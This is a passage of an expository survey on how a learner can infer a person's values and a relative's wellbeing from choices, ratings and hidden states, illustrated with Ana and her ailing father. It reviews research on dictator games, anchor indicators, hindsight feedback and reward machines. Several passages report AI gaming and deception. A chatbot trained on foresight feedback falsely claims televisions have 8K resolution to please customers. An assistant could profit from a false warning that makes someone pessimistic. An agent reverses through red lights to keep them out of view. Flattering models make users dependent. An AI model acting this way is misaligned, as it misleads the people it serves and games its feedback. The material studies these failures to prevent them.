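If it holds, the expected error in the belief after t steps is at most c(1 − αᵗ)/(1 − α), where c grows with the errors in the estimated model. Old errors fade fast enough that the expected error never exceeds c/(1 − α).

For Ana's calls, κ_Φ is 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4, so the second factor in α is 2.8. Suppose that a good week follows a good one with probability 0.6 and a poor one with probability 0.4. Then κ_P = 0.8 and α = 0.56, and the error never exceeds about 2.3c. If the probabilities are instead 0.8 and 0.3, then κ_P = 0.5 and α = 1.4, and the guarantee no longer holds. The errors might still stay small, since the condition is sufficient but not necessary. The condition is hardest to satisfy when the state changes slowly, as in a long illness, because last month's mistake still affects this month's belief.

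The bound on the error in the inferred reward has three parts. The first comes from the limited number of comparisons and disappears as people supply more. The second comes from a mathematical adjustment that keeps the estimate stable when the comparisons aren't varied enough. The third comes from the learner's inaccurate model, and more comparisons don't remove it. If an assistant has the wrong idea of how Ana's father's illness develops, it could collect her answers for years and still misjudge how much his wellbeing matters to her.

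## Learning how much someone cares about another person's wellbeing

To act for Ana, an assistant needs to know how much she cares about her father's wellbeing, how well he is, and what she counts as being well. He might be free of pain but see nobody all week, and Ana may or may not count that as a good week. Her behaviour doesn't show any of this directly, because it also depends on what she thinks her help achieves.

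### Weight and believed effect

Let w be the number of euros that a good week for her father, instead of a poor one, is worth to Ana. Let Δ be the amount by which she believes a care visit raises the chance of a good week. The most she will pay for a visit is then

maximum price = w × Δ

Suppose she would pay at most 60 euros for the visit. If she thinks it raises the chance by 0.3, her weight is 200. If she thinks it raises the chance by 0.1, her weight is 600. Offering her the same visit at many different prices would measure the 60 more exactly but would not separate her belief from her weight. As with her comparisons of weeks, if we misjudge her beliefs, we will also misjudge her values.

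An observer who only wants to predict whether Ana will buy a visit doesn't need to separate them, but an assistant does once it knows something she doesn't. Suppose the assistant finds a physiotherapist who charges 100 euros and raises the chance of a good week by 0.25. If Ana's weight is 200, the visit is worth 50 euros to her, and the assistant should decline. If her weight is 600, it is worth 150 euros, and the assistant should book.

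The assistant could ask Ana what she expects from a visit, or show her figures that she trusts before she chooses. It would still have to find out what she means by a good week. Suppose she believes a visit raises the chance of a comfortable week by 0.3 and the chance of a sociable week by 0.1. Her 60 euros could then reflect a value of 200 euros on comfort alone, 600 on company alone, or some mixture. A choice that affects only one of them would help tell these apart. If a lunch club raises the chance of a sociable week by 0.4 and does nothing for comfort, and she would pay at most 24 euros for it, then she values company at 60 euros and comfort at 180, assuming the two values add.

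### Concern for people one cannot affect

Like Wentworth, Ana may care about distant strangers she cannot help. Δ is then zero for every action, so w does not affect her choices. Some economists treat preferences as only a summary of choices, a view known as *revealed preference*. On a strict version of this view, there is no fact about how much Ana cares about these strangers.

de Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, avoids this conclusion by defining a value as how a person would judge an outcome if they encountered it. He values not having a scorpion in his bedroom, although he has never had occasion to run away from one. He calls the task of predicting such values from a limited sample of behaviour the *value generalization problem*, and notes that it grows with the power of the AI. A system that chooses songs needs to know only what its user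 likes to hear. One that could affect people Ana will never reach would need to know what she wants for them.

The scorpion case is easier because someone could put a scorpion in his bedroom and see how he reacts. To learn how much Ana cares about strangers she can't affect, the learner has to rely on what she says or on what it knows about her other values.

She might say that she would give 30 euros for a stranger to have a good week, if she could. The question assumes that her money would help the stranger, which it can't in real life, so her answer directly measures how much weight she gives the stranger's wellbeing. But she doesn't have to pay, and she may want to sound generous. The learner could check this by comparing what she says she would give to strangers she can help with what she actually gives them. If she says 30 euros there too but gives only 10, the learner might divide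 her other answers by three, assuming she exaggerates equally in both cases.

Inference from other values is de Font-Reaulx's own proposal. He has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin, but is confident that the cousin doesn't want a scorpion in the bedroom either, because it would threaten things that nearly everybody values, such as health. In general, he writes the value of an outcome o as

V(o) = r(o) + Σᵢ Impact(o, xᵢ)

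Here r(o) is the value of o for its own sake, and Impact(o, xᵢ) is the expected value with respect to a further outcome xᵢ if o happens, minus the same quantity if it doesn't. In his example, Miriam gets vaccinated because she doesn't want flu. To put numbers on it, suppose having flu is worth −100 to her and avoiding it 0, and she believes the vaccine cuts her risk from 0.4 to 0.1. The vaccination is then worth 30 to her, even if she gets nothing else out of it. An ordinary utility function would include the 30 but not the reason for it, so a learner could not infer from it that she would also value a mask.

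To infer the 100 from the 30, a learner would also need to know how much Miriam thinks the vaccine reduces her risk, just as it needs to know what Ana expects from a visit.

The proposal also helps least with what people value for its own sake. Ana's care for her father is equally consistent with a general concern for people, including strangers, and with a concern for him alone. Donations to strangers would be evidence of the general concern. But to infer that she also cares about strangers she can't help, the learner must assume that her concern doesn't depend on whether she has any influence, and none of her choices could confirm that assumption. It seems reasonable, since most people would find it odd to stop caring about someone because a telephone line had gone down. De Font-Reaulx argues for his approach from examples and from research on how brains compute value, but reports no experiment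 with a learner that uses it.

### Inferring motives in dictator games

Laboratory experiments can remove uncertainty about effects by showing people exactly what each choice does. In a *binary dictator game*, a chooser picks one of two options, each giving a certain number of points to the chooser and a certain number to a passive recipient. Stanley, Zhang and Lewis (2025) used such games in *Inferring Hidden Motives* to study how people work out what someone else cares about.

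Even when the effects of a choice are known, the choice seldom reveals a single motive. Someone who chooses an option that gives them 4 more points and the recipient 2 more might be generous, selfish or competitive. Giving up 2 points so that the recipient gains 4 rules out the selfish and competitive explanations. The usual version of the game, in which the chooser divides a fixed sum, can't separate generosity from a dislike of inequality, because every point given away up to an equal split also narrows the gap. Varying the two payoffs independently can separate these motives. If the chooser gets 2 points either way and the recipient gets 3 or 5, a generous chooser picks the 5 and an envious one picks the 3.

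In Stanley and Zhang's model, an observer starts with a probability distribution over the weights the chooser puts on their own payoff and on the recipient's. Fuller versions add weights for being behind (envy) and for being ahead (guilt). After each choice, the observer updates this distribution by Bayes' rule, assuming that the chooser follows the softmax rule. In simulations, the inferred weight on the recipient's payoff correlated with the true weight at 0.886 after 24 rounds. The inference was less accurate for choosers who behaved more randomly.

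In the first experiment, 83 participants watched four computer-controlled characters choose, and predicted their later choices. One character wanted a high total for both players, one cared only about its own points, one wanted to beat the recipient, and one wanted few points for itself. The researchers then compared several models of how the participants made their predictions. A lower score means a better fit:

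| How the model represents the observer | Error score |
|---|---|
| Updates beliefs about continuous weights | 5,811 |
| Updates beliefs about a few types of person (best found) | about 8,470 |
| Has beliefs about weights but never updates them | 10,684 |
| Uses only the character's latest choice | 12,058 |
| Guesses at random | 13,272 |
| Sorts characters into good and evil | 14,640 |
| Starts with the true proportions of the four types | 17,381 |

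The last two models did worse than random guessing, but Stanley and colleagues fixed those models' starting beliefs in advance, whereas they fitted the leading model's starting beliefs to each participant. The second row is a fairer comparison because they also fitted the starting beliefs of that model, the best of more than 15,000 that sort characters into a few types. Participants' predictions still fitted better with a model in which characters differ by degree, even though the characters actually came in four types.

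That result is about how people see others, but a few types may be enough to describe how people actually differ. The economist Adrian Bruhin and his co-authors sorted participants into three stable types and found that estimates for each individual added little or nothing to the accuracy of predictions in further games.

In Stanley's second experiment, 73 students played in groups of four to eight, alternately making their own choices and predicting each other's. The payoffs varied at random between 1 and 5 points. Of the 526 candidate utility functions, the best had seven parameters. By its estimates, most people put some positive weight on a stranger's payoff but about nine times as much on their own. They disliked being ahead more than being behind, though they expected other people to dislike being behind more.

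Only the ratios of the weights are meaningful here, because weights of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 predict the same choices as weights of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8 if the noise doubles too. The estimates also depend on the formula. A different formula, which measures payoffs as gains and losses around the midpoint of 3, fitted 37 of the 73 participants better. The ratio of nine to one concerns small numbers of points for fellow students, so it is weak evidence of what Ana would do for her father.

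People seem to make this kind of inference in everyday interactions. Quillien et al. (2023) found that when people estimated how much others valued them from sparse evidence, their estimates matched those of an ideal Bayesian reasoner. Signs that someone valued them little made participants angrier, even when the total payoffs stayed the same.

Everyone can see the points in a dictator game, but their effect on the recipient's life remains hidden. A learner that knew exactly how much weight Ana gives her father's wellbeing would still need some way to measure that wellbeing.

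### Estimating wellbeing from imperfect indicators

Psychologists often treat a quality they can't observe, such as intelligence, as a hidden variable that affects several things they can observe. Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020) applied this idea to Twitter (now X) in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*. Recommendation systems at the time mostly predicted what users would click on or reply to, but people also reply to posts that make them angry. The researchers instead estimated the probability that a user values a post, given everything the user did with it.

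If nobody observes value, we can't learn from clicks and replies alone how strongly each is linked to it. The method therefore uses an *anchor*, one indicator whose relationship to value the designer is willing to assume. On Twitter the anchor was the "See less often" button, and Milli and colleagues assumed that users don't value the posts on which they press it.

Ana's father can illustrate the calculation. Suppose he asks for help in 20% of weeks, always in poor ones, and that nothing else affects whether he asks. If half of all weeks are poor, he asks in 0.2 / 0.5 = 40% of the poor weeks. The assistant's records show that he asks in 10% of the weeks with a cheerful call and in 35% of those with a gloomy one. Since he asks only in poor weeks,

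P(poor | tone) = P(asks | tone) / P(asks | poor)

This gives 0.10 / 0.4 = 0.25 after a cheerful call and 0.35 / 0.4 = 0.875 after a gloomy one, the same values Ana got from Bayes' rule in the first example. The assistant has learned how far to trust the tone of the call without ever observing W.

It had to assume that half the weeks are poor. If it had assumed 40%, the answers would have been 0.2 and 0.7. Milli and colleagues consider this unimportant because the assumption only changes the scale, and a system that ranks posts needs only their order. The scale matters to Ana because she has to decide whether a visit is worth its price.

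The general method lets the indicators influence each other and the anchor, under three conditions. First, the anchor must carry information about value whatever the other indicators show. Second, it must not influence those indicators. Third, once a user has given the anchor feedback, anything else that prompted it must provide no further information about value.

If the anchor doesn't work as the designer assumes, the errors spread to everything else. The next table repeats the calculation for three ways the father might behave. Each time, the assistant assumes that he asks only in poor weeks and that the tone of the call doesn't affect whether he asks. The correct answers are 0.25 and 0.875 in all three cases.

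| When he asks for help | Estimated chance of a poor week, cheerful call | Gloomy call |
|---|---|---|
| In 40% of poor weeks | 0.25 | 0.875 |
| In 40% of poor weeks and 10% of good ones | 0.35 | 0.725 |
| In 30% of poor weeks when he sounds cheerful, 50% when he sounds gloomy | 0.17 | 0.99 |

Needless requests make the calls look less informative than they are. The last row is more worrying because a father who hides his troubles tends to hide them from the anchor too. The assistant then trusts his cheerful voice more than it should, and longer records won't correct this.

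The designer can allow for tone influencing the anchor, but then needs to know how often the man sounds cheerful in good weeks and in poor ones. Milli and colleagues estimated the equivalent rates for Twitter by comparing posts shown at random with posts chosen by its algorithm, which they assumed were more valuable on the whole. An assistant could likewise compare weeks without a carer, when 60% of calls are cheerful, with weeks when a carer visits, when 78% are. If it assumes that 50% of weeks without a carer and 80% of weeks with one are good, it can solve two equations to get the earlier figures of 0.9 for good weeks and 0.3 for poor ones.

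This works only if visits affect the calls solely through his wellbeing. If the carer also reminds him to sound cheerful for his daughter, and 84% of the calls are cheerful as a result, the same equations give 1.0 and 0.2. The assistant would then infer that a gloomy call always means a poor week. Milli and colleagues warn of the same problem with an algorithm trained to attract clicks, since people may click more on its choices for reasons other than value. They call the procedure a heuristic for rough estimates.

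An anchor can also leave something out. Suppose the father asks for help when he is ill but never when he is lonely. The hidden variable that best explains the records will then be illness, so the assistant will measure that well instead of what it was meant to measure. Milli and colleagues acknowledge that the anchor and the assumed links between variables give "value" its meaning, and that a designer who picks a different anchor is measuring something slightly different. Using data from millions of users, their model ranked a retweet as stronger evidence of value than a reply, and a reply as stronger than a click. The ordering is plausible, but they had no direct record of value to check it against, and they didn't want to use engagement figures because value was meant to differ from engagement. They judged the model by whether its conclusions made sense.

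### Feedback once the outcome is known

Sometimes a hidden state is revealed later, and it may be enough to wait until then before asking for a judgement. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) contrast *foresight* feedback, which people give at the end of a conversation, with *hindsight* feedback, which they give after seeing the consequences. Foresight feedback depends on people's expectations, which the AI can influence. Ana would rate coached weeks lower, on average, if she first read a medical report that revealed W.

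Waiting for real outcomes is slow and may expose people to harm, so Liang and colleagues simulate the outcomes. In their main test, a chatbot advises a customer who can't see the full details of three products. A larger language model plays the customer and decides what to buy. A simulation then reveals whether the product meets the customer's requirement. The larger model also compares pairs of these episodes and picks the one that went better in each pair. The chatbot learns from about 10,000 of these comparisons.

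With foresight feedback, the simulated customers' satisfaction rose during training while the true value of their purchases fell below zero. In one example, the chatbot claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did. With hindsight feedback, satisfaction and true value both rose.

Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people to use the finished chatbots and asked them to rate the service before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirement. True value was −1 for an unsuitable purchase and 0 for buying nothing. For a suitable purchase, it was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid.

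| | Trained on foresight | Trained on hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True value | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

The two chatbots' ratings before the outcome hardly differed, so anyone who saw only those ratings would have judged the chatbots equally good. These early ratings correlated significantly with true value only for the chatbot trained on hindsight. However, people took part only in the tests, and a language model provided all the training feedback.

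The simulation runs without access to what the chatbot said, so the chatbot can't improve its score by making the simulation more optimistic. This removes the incentive to mislead even if the simulation is inaccurate. Errors in the simulation still do damage, as do errors in the agent's model under Hibbard's proposal. If the simulation used the tone of the call as evidence of the father's condition, coaching would mislead it just as it misleads Ana.

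The shop is also an easier case, because a television either has 8K resolution or doesn't, and the customer finds out which. Ana may never learn how her father's week was, or may learn only months later. By then, her judgement may reflect a change in what she wants as well as better information.

### Assistants trained for long-term wellbeing

Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) want developers to apply the same idea to people's lives. In *Position*, a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, they argue that companies should offer at least one optional mode of their language models trained and tested for users' long-term wellbeing. They intend it for conversations about relationships, habits and hard decisions, where the answer a person wants to hear often doesn't help. They think users' immediate approval is a reasonable goal for coding or summarising.

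Their example is a user who keeps asking for reassurance about someone's ambiguous romantic signals. "They're probably just busy" may be a fine answer once, but repeating it every few days for weeks can keep the user from looking honestly at the situation. Rating each answer separately would not penalise this repetition.

They propose several signals. Those needing the fewest resources are features of individual replies that psychologists associate with wellbeing, such as helping the user see another person's point of view. Researchers would first have to check that these features predict later outcomes. A model that predicts from part of a conversation how things will turn out would need more resources. Comparing whole series of conversations and preferring those that end in less regret would need the most. Researchers would measure outcomes through voluntary follow-ups days or weeks later,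 and through established questionnaires such as the Satisfaction with Life Scale.

Which questionnaire to use depends partly on what wellbeing is. Philosophers have proposed that it consists in pleasure and the absence of pain (the hedonic account), in getting what one wants, or in having certain goods, such as health, friendship and achievement, whether or not one wants them (objective accounts). The choice makes no difference in most weeks, but it does if Ana's father gives up a painkiller because it makes him too drowsy to finish the book he is writing. His daily mood score falls, while a measure of whether he is living as he wants rises. The result of an objective measure depends on how much weight it gives to the pain and to the book. Anderson and colleagues don't choose between such theories, but they reject momentary pleasure as a sufficient measure, pointing out that a woman in labour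 may be in great pain and extremely happy.

The paper reports no experiment of its own. It cites Cheng and others (2025), who found that language models endorse questionable accounts of a situation more often than people do. It also cites Luettgau and others (2025), who found that people readily follow personal advice from AI but are no better off for it, and Cheng and others (2026), who found that flattering models make users more dependent and less inclined to help others. Finally, it cites press reports of users whose delusions grew over weeks of conversation. Together, these sources are good evidence that approval is a poor guide to wellbeing, but they don't show that a model trained on the proposed signals would do better.

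One objection is that nobody can measure long-term wellbeing well enough to train on it. Follow-ups are sparse and biased, and collecting them could turn into surveillance. Anderson and colleagues accept that measurement is difficult, but reply that companies already train on stand-ins such as engagement, which shape people's lives without anyone checking how. They also call for collecting minimal data from volunteers.

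The reply is persuasive about testing models but less so about training them. To have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement as small as a tenth of a standard deviation, a study needs almost 1,600 people in each group. People who agree to a follow-up may also differ from those who don't. And a questionnaire is only an indicator of wellbeing, so a model trained to raise the answers could learn to change how people describe their lives without improving them. Anderson and colleagues would use follow-ups for evaluation first, and for training only where researchers have validated them.

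Another objection is paternalism. Any measure of wellbeing includes contested values, so a model that pushes back for the sake of a user's long-term good may push them towards somebody else's idea of it. The paper proposes letting users choose whether the assistant carries out requests, thinks along with them or challenges them. The assistant should briefly explain any disagreement in terms of the user's own goals, and the user should be able to overrule it. Anderson and colleagues concede that defaults and labels would still steer people, and want those audited as well.

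Consent is more complicated when the wellbeing in question is someone else's. If Ana switches such a mode on for her father's sake, she can overrule the assistant, but the weeks it scores are his. He might prefer his book to his comfort when Ana would not. The paper calls for limits on harm to people other than the user, but those limits don't determine whose idea of a good week the assistant should use. If Ana wants her father's life to go well by his own standards, the assistant has to learn those standards from him. If she has her own idea of what is good for him, an assistant that learns only from her choices will impose that idea on him.

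## Whether a hidden state belongs to a moment or to a history

Until now, the father's wellbeing has had one value a week, and Ana's utility has been the sum of those values. Much of what people want for each other doesn't fit this pattern. Her father's pain has a value at every moment, but whether he had a good year depends on how the whole year went. Whether he rightfully owns his house depends on how it came to him, perhaps decades ago. If an earlier seller had stolen it, everything could look exactly the same today. Personal identity may work the same way. If someone made a perfect copy of the father and destroyed the original, many people would say that Ana had lost her father, even if nobody could tell the copy from him.

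Ownership still has a date, since the house may be his on Monday and Ana's on Tuesday. A definition of such a variable therefore has to specify both when it has a value and which events determine that value:

| | Has a value for | Depends on events |
|---|---|---|
| Pain on Monday | Monday | on Monday |
| A good year | the year | during the year |
| Rightful ownership on Monday | Monday | at any time up to Monday |
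| Being the man who raised Ana | each moment | at any time since then |

### Separability over time

A utility that is separable over time, as a return is, adds up a separate term for each time:

U(s₁, …, s_T) = u₁(s₁) + … + u_T(s_T)

The philosopher John Broome discusses this assumption in *Weighing Lives* as "separability of times", alongside a parallel assumption about people, "separability of lives". Normative reductionism is the more general view that the value of a world history is the sum of the values of its parts. If it is true, anyone comparing two histories that differ only in March can ignore the rest of the year. An object's mass is the sum of the masses of its parts, but the enjoyment of a novel doesn't add up page by page, because the last page means little to someone who has skipped the others.

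A separable utility can still be sensitive to order. Score the father's weeks from 0 to 10, and compare the histories 2, 5, 8 and 8, 5, 2. Both add up to 15. If Ana gives the three weeks weights of 1, 2 and 3, the improving history is worth 2 + 10 + 24 = 36 and the declining one 8 + 10 + 6 = 24. These weights have the same effect as a bonus for improvement. Adding half the difference between the last week and the first to the plain total gives

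s₁ + s₂ + s₃ + ½(s₃ − s₁) = ½s₁ + s₂ + 1½s₃

which is half of the weighted sum. So a preference for improvement is no proof that Ana cares about anything beyond the separate weeks. It would be if she minded every decline but gave no credit for a recovery.

Now suppose that Ana's main concern is that no week should be terrible, and that she scores a history by its lowest week. Take two weeks, each worth either 0 or 10. If her utility were a sum, it would satisfy

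u(0, 0) + u(10, 10) = u(0, 10) + u(10, 0)

because each side contains the same four terms. But with the lowest week as the score, the left side is 0 + 10 = 10 and the right side is 0 + 0 = 0. No choice of terms or weights can remove the difference.

The test corresponds to a choice between two coin tosses. One gives the father either two bad weeks or two good ones, and the other gives him one of each, in either order. Each week has an even chance of being good with either toss, so a person with a separable utility is indifferent. Ana isn't, because her expected score is 5 with the first toss and 0 with the second. The same test shows that utility can't be a sum for someone who wants their beliefs about the past to be true. If a true belief is worth 1 and a false one 0, the two matching combinations of belief and fact add up to 2, and the two mismatched ones add up to 0.

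A change of scale can sometimes turn the utility of a history into a sum over its weeks. If the utility of two weeks is the product of their values, its logarithm is a sum that ranks histories that are certain to happen in the same order. But the sum ranks gambles differently, so an assistant that used it would make different choices. If the utility is instead the value of the lowest week, no change of scale can turn it into a sum, even for histories that are certain. The histories (0, 0), (0, 10) and (10, 0) tie, so in a sum, raising either week from 0 to 10 would add nothing. Then (10, 10) would have to tie with them too, though its lowest week is 10.

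Separability also depends on the unit of time. If Ana wants each year to have at most two terrible weeks, her utility can be a sum over years but not over weeks. A designer could make each step of the model a year long, but an assistant that decides every week whether to send a carer needs to know how many terrible weeks the year has already had.

### Restoring a Markov reward with memory

A reward that depends on earlier events, and not just on the present state and action, is *non-Markovian*, and the usual methods of planning don't apply to it directly. The remedy is to add a memory variable to the state. For the lowest week, let m be the lowest score so far, starting at 10:

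mₜ = min(mₜ₋₁, sₜ)

rₜ = mₜ − mₜ₋₁

| Week | Score | Lowest so far | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 8 | −2 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 | −5 |
| 3 | 6 | 3 | 0 |

The rewards add up to −7, which is the lowest score minus the starting value of 10. Every reward now depends only on the week's score and the memory, so ordinary planning works again. The assistant's best action also depends on the memory. Suppose a care visit would raise a week's score from 5 to 8. If the lowest score so far is 3, the visit adds nothing to Ana's score. If the lowest is 7, the visit prevents a fall to 5 and is worth 2.

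Discounting would change the objective. With γ = 0.9, a fall from 10 to 0 counts as a loss of 10 if it happens in the first week and about 3.5 if it happens in the eleventh, so an assistant would gain by postponing the terrible week. Ana's score gives the fall the same weight in either week.

A designer could always use the entire record as the memory, but if each week of a year is scored from 0 to 10 in whole numbers, there are about 10⁵⁴ possible records. A memory that keeps only the lowest score so far has 11 possible values. An unrestricted memory also makes it possible to explain any behavior as optimal, because, as Kosoy pointed out, rewards that use such a memory can make any policy optimal. A learner therefore has to find a small memory that accounts for what people say about whole histories.

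### Learning what to remember

Early, Bewley and colleagues (2022), in *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning*, assume that a person watches a history step by step and gives it a single score. The score is the sum of rewards that depend on the state, the action and a hidden memory h:

G = Σₜ R(sₜ, aₜ, hₜ₊₁), where hₜ₊₁ = δ(hₜ, sₜ, aₜ)

The learner must estimate the reward function R, the starting memory and the rule δ that updates it from only the states, the actions and the total scores. This is a case of *multiple instance learning*, where each label applies to a collection of items rather than a single item. The researchers use an LSTM (long short-term memory), a neural network that carries a list of numbers from one step to the next and learns how to update it.

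The experiments use five tasks in which the visible state leaves out something that matters. In four of them, an agent moves around a square for 100 steps and the state contains only the agent's position. In Timer, the agent loses a point for each step in a treasure zone during the first half of the episode and gains a point for each step there afterwards. In Moving, the zone slides from side to side. In Key, the treasure is worth nothing until the agent has fetched a key from another zone, and in Charger, its value grows with the time the agent has spent charging. In the fifth task, a simulated spacecraft has to spend 50 steps on a landing pad, then take off and hover.

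The next table gives average squared errors for Key and for Dial, a simpler test in which each item turns a dial up or down and the reward is an item's value times the dial's position.

| Model | Key, total score | Key, single steps | Dial, total score | Dial, single steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 7.764 | 0.011 | 5.489 | 0.954 |
| Memory, predicts the total directly | 0.360 | 0.010 | 0.434 | 0.244 |
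| Memory, adds up predicted rewards | 0.488 | 0.002 | 0.111 | 0.026 |
| The same, with direct access to the current step | 0.391 | 0.001 | 0.121 | 0.022 |

Memory made the predicted totals far more accurate. But the model that predicted the total in Key most accurately was ten times worse than the best model at identifying which steps had earned it. Such errors affected the agents that Early and colleagues trained on the learned rewards. In the spacecraft task, only the last model in the table produced agents that reliably learned to hover. Agents also needed to see the memory. Those that received the true rewards without it did poorly because they couldn't tell whether they had the key.

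In the spacecraft and Timer tasks, agents that used the best learned model even outperformed agents with the true rewards and the true memory. The researchers suggest that the learned memory was easier for the agents to use. The models also tolerated some noise in the labels. In the four navigation tasks, except for single-step rewards in Timer, the best model predicted better than the memoryless model did with perfect labels until at least 30% of its own labels were swapped.

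These results give little evidence of how well the method would work with Ana. Programs supplied all the labels as exact numbers, and the researchers gave the models a two-dimensional memory because they knew two dimensions would suffice. The theory also requires that the hidden memory never affect later states of the world. "Lowest week so far" meets this condition because it only records what has happened. The father's health doesn't, since an illness this week changes what he can do next week. To learn about his health, the assistant would need a model like the POMDPs of earlier sections, with the memory added.

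### When the memory is in the evaluator

The hidden memory may also belong to the person who gives the score. Psychologists have found that people rate an experience mostly by its most intense moment and its last one, rather than by adding up all its moments. This is called the *peak-end rule*. A simple version for Ana would average the best week and the final week, which gives 8 for the history 2, 5, 8 and 5 for the history 8, 5, 2. The weights 1, 2 and 3 also give the improving history a higher score, so this comparison doesn't distinguish the two rules. Changing 2, 5, 8 to 2, 8, 8 does distinguish them, because the peak-end score stays at 8 while the weighted sum rises from 36 to 42.

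Even if Ana's answers fit the peak-end rule perfectly, we can't tell from them whether she values a good ending or just remembers endings better. An assistant that takes the rule as her preference will save its effort for the best week and the last, while one that treats it as a mistake will try to improve every week equally. Early and colleagues leave this question to others, though they argue that the learner has to model the bias either way.

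Moods raise the same problem. Suppose Ana values the father's weeks at 6 without a care visit and 8 with one, but the carer's reports reach her after a tiring weekly meeting, when she rates everything 3 points lower. She therefore rates weeks without a visit 6 and weeks with one 5. A learner that doesn't account for her mood will infer that visits do harm.

*A Theoretical Framework for Partially-Observed Reward States in RLHF* (Kausik, Mutti and colleagues, 2025) extends the theory of RLHF to people whose feedback depends on internal states that the learner only partly observes. In its model, people can give feedback during an interaction as well as at the end. The model covers numerical ratings ("cardinal feedback") and comparisons ("dueling feedback").

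For ratings, two algorithms that model the internal state provably learn with less regret than a learner that treats every possible record as a separate state. Ten weekly calls, each cheerful or gloomy, can make 1,024 different records, whereas three moods over ten weeks make only 30 combinations of mood and week. Summarising whole records can still help if each internal state depends on the one before and feedback is frequent.

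Learning from comparisons is harder than learning from ratings. One obvious way to adapt a method designed for ratings fails because the learner's total regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds. Kausik and colleagues give a different conversion that preserves the method's guarantees.

Low regret doesn't determine what the assistant should be trying to achieve. If Ana's mood is part of the reward, the assistant can get more reward by sending Ana reports when she is cheerful. If she wants her ratings to be about her father, the learner has to estimate the effect of her mood and then leave it out of the objective.

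### Happiness as departure from expectation

A person's feelings can depend on the past through what they had expected. Daswani and Leike (2015), in *A Definition of Happiness for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, define an agent's happiness at time t as

happinessₜ = rₜ + γ V̂(hₜ) − V̂(hₜ₋₁)

where V̂(h) is the total future reward the agent expects after history h. Reinforcement-learning researchers call this quantity the temporal difference error, and many algorithms learn by reducing it. It combines what the agent has just received with any change in its prospects. In one of their examples, Mary is enjoying a free drink on a plane when she hears that the engines have failed. The drink is a reward, but her expected future has become so much worse that she is unhappy.

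Happiness in this sense has a value at each moment, but the same week can be happy or unhappy depending on what came before. Daswani and Leike prove that an agent that knows its environment perfectly has an expected happiness of zero, because only luck can surprise it, and good and bad luck cancel out on average. They connect this with studies in which people eventually returned to their usual level of happiness after a major life event.

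If each step is discounted by γ as usual, the expectations cancel in pairs when happiness is added up over a complete history, and the total is the return minus the value the agent expected at the start. Suppose the father expects two weeks worth 5 each, and ignore discounting. If the weeks turn out as expected, his happiness is 0 in both. If the assistant instead falsely warns him beforehand to expect only 2 a week, his happiness is 4 − 10 = −6 when he hears the warning. If he remains pessimistic after the first week, his happiness is then 5 + 2 − 4 = 3 in the first week and 5 − 2 = 3 in the second. The total is still 0, so an objective that covers the whole history doesn't reward the deception. But an assistant that started counting after the warning would record a gain of 6, which would give it a reason to make him needlessly pessimistic.

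Evidence that the definition describes human happiness is weak. Daswani and Leike tested it on happiness ratings from 17,658 people who had played a gambling game on their phones. The average correlation between predicted and reported happiness was 0.56. A model that equated happiness with accumulated reward did about as well, at 0.59. Daswani and Leike call the result inconclusive because the expected reward in the game was close to zero, so the difference between actual and expected reward was nearly the same as the reward itself.

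### Reward machines

A *reward machine* represents the memory explicitly as a diagram with a finite number of states. Events move the agent from one state to another, and some of these moves earn a reward. Toro Icarte and colleagues introduced the idea in 2018. In their best-known example, a robot has to fetch coffee and take it to an office. The machine starts in "no coffee", moves to "has coffee" when the robot reaches the coffee machine, and gives a reward of 1 when the robot then enters the office. The robot's position determines the reward only when combined with the machine's state.

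The machine depends on detecting when an event has occurred, and many events are themselves hidden. *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* (Li, Chen et al., 2024) shows how errors can build up. A mining robot has to dig up gold and take it to a depot, but it can't reliably tell gold from worthless pyrite. It assigns each square a probability of containing gold. The simplest method counts any square above 0.5 as gold, so the robot digs at a nearby pyrite square that it rates at 0.6 and heads for the depot without any gold.

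Keeping a probability for each state of the machine fails if the agent treats repeated evidence as independent, even though it seems more careful. After the robot digs once in a square with a 0.3 chance of gold, its belief that it has gold is 0.3. After a second dig there, its belief is 1 − 0.7² = 0.51, and it keeps rising with each dig, although digging again in the same place can't help. An assistant would make the same mistake if it gave an ambiguous letter a 0.3 chance of reporting that the father had a good day, read it ten times, and became 97% sure that he did.

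Li and colleagues propose training a model to predict the machine's state from the whole record, so that it learns which pieces of evidence are connected. In four simulated environments, agents that used this method did almost as well as agents given every event. The other methods sometimes led to dangerous behaviour. In one environment, where the camera only faced forwards, an agent that treated its best guess about each event as certain learned to reverse through red lights, which saved time and kept the light out of view. In another, an agent that multiplied probabilities as if they were independent stayed in the hall of a house and came to assign a very high probability to the kitchen being clean.

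The successful method needs training examples that record the machine's true state, and the agents also received their true rewards during training. There may be nobody who can supply either for Ana's father. General-purpose models could reduce the need for labels for individual events. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, recognised events in the traffic environment nearly as well as a purpose-built classifier, without training on the task.

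All of this assumes that the designer already knows the machine. Verginis, Koprulu and colleagues (2022), in *Joint Learning of Reward Machines and Policies*, let the agent learn the machine and where events occur together. They prove that the agent eventually finds a machine equivalent to the true one if its estimates of the events become right more often than wrong and it explores for long enough in each episode. They also show that if the agent mistakes an ordinary square for the office, the same apparent sequence of events may earn a reward one time and nothing the next, in which case no machine can fit the data.

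The algorithm in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) allows for errors in the records. It scores a candidate machine by its length plus a penalty for every example the machine fails to explain, with smaller penalties for uncertain examples. When the detector for one important event was right 90% of the time, the agent did about as well as one with a perfect hand-written machine. With detectors that were right 80% of the time, agents learned to visit up to three places in a given order, but did less well with four and much worse with five. The researchers explain that the chance of recording a successful episode without errors falls exponentially with the length of the task.

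The method also requires knowing for certain when the agent has succeeded or failed, and it updates the machine's state using the independence assumption that misled the mining robot. The agent's reward is the increase in its belief that it has finished the task, so a detector that kept making the same mistake in the same place could give the agent a reason to return there.

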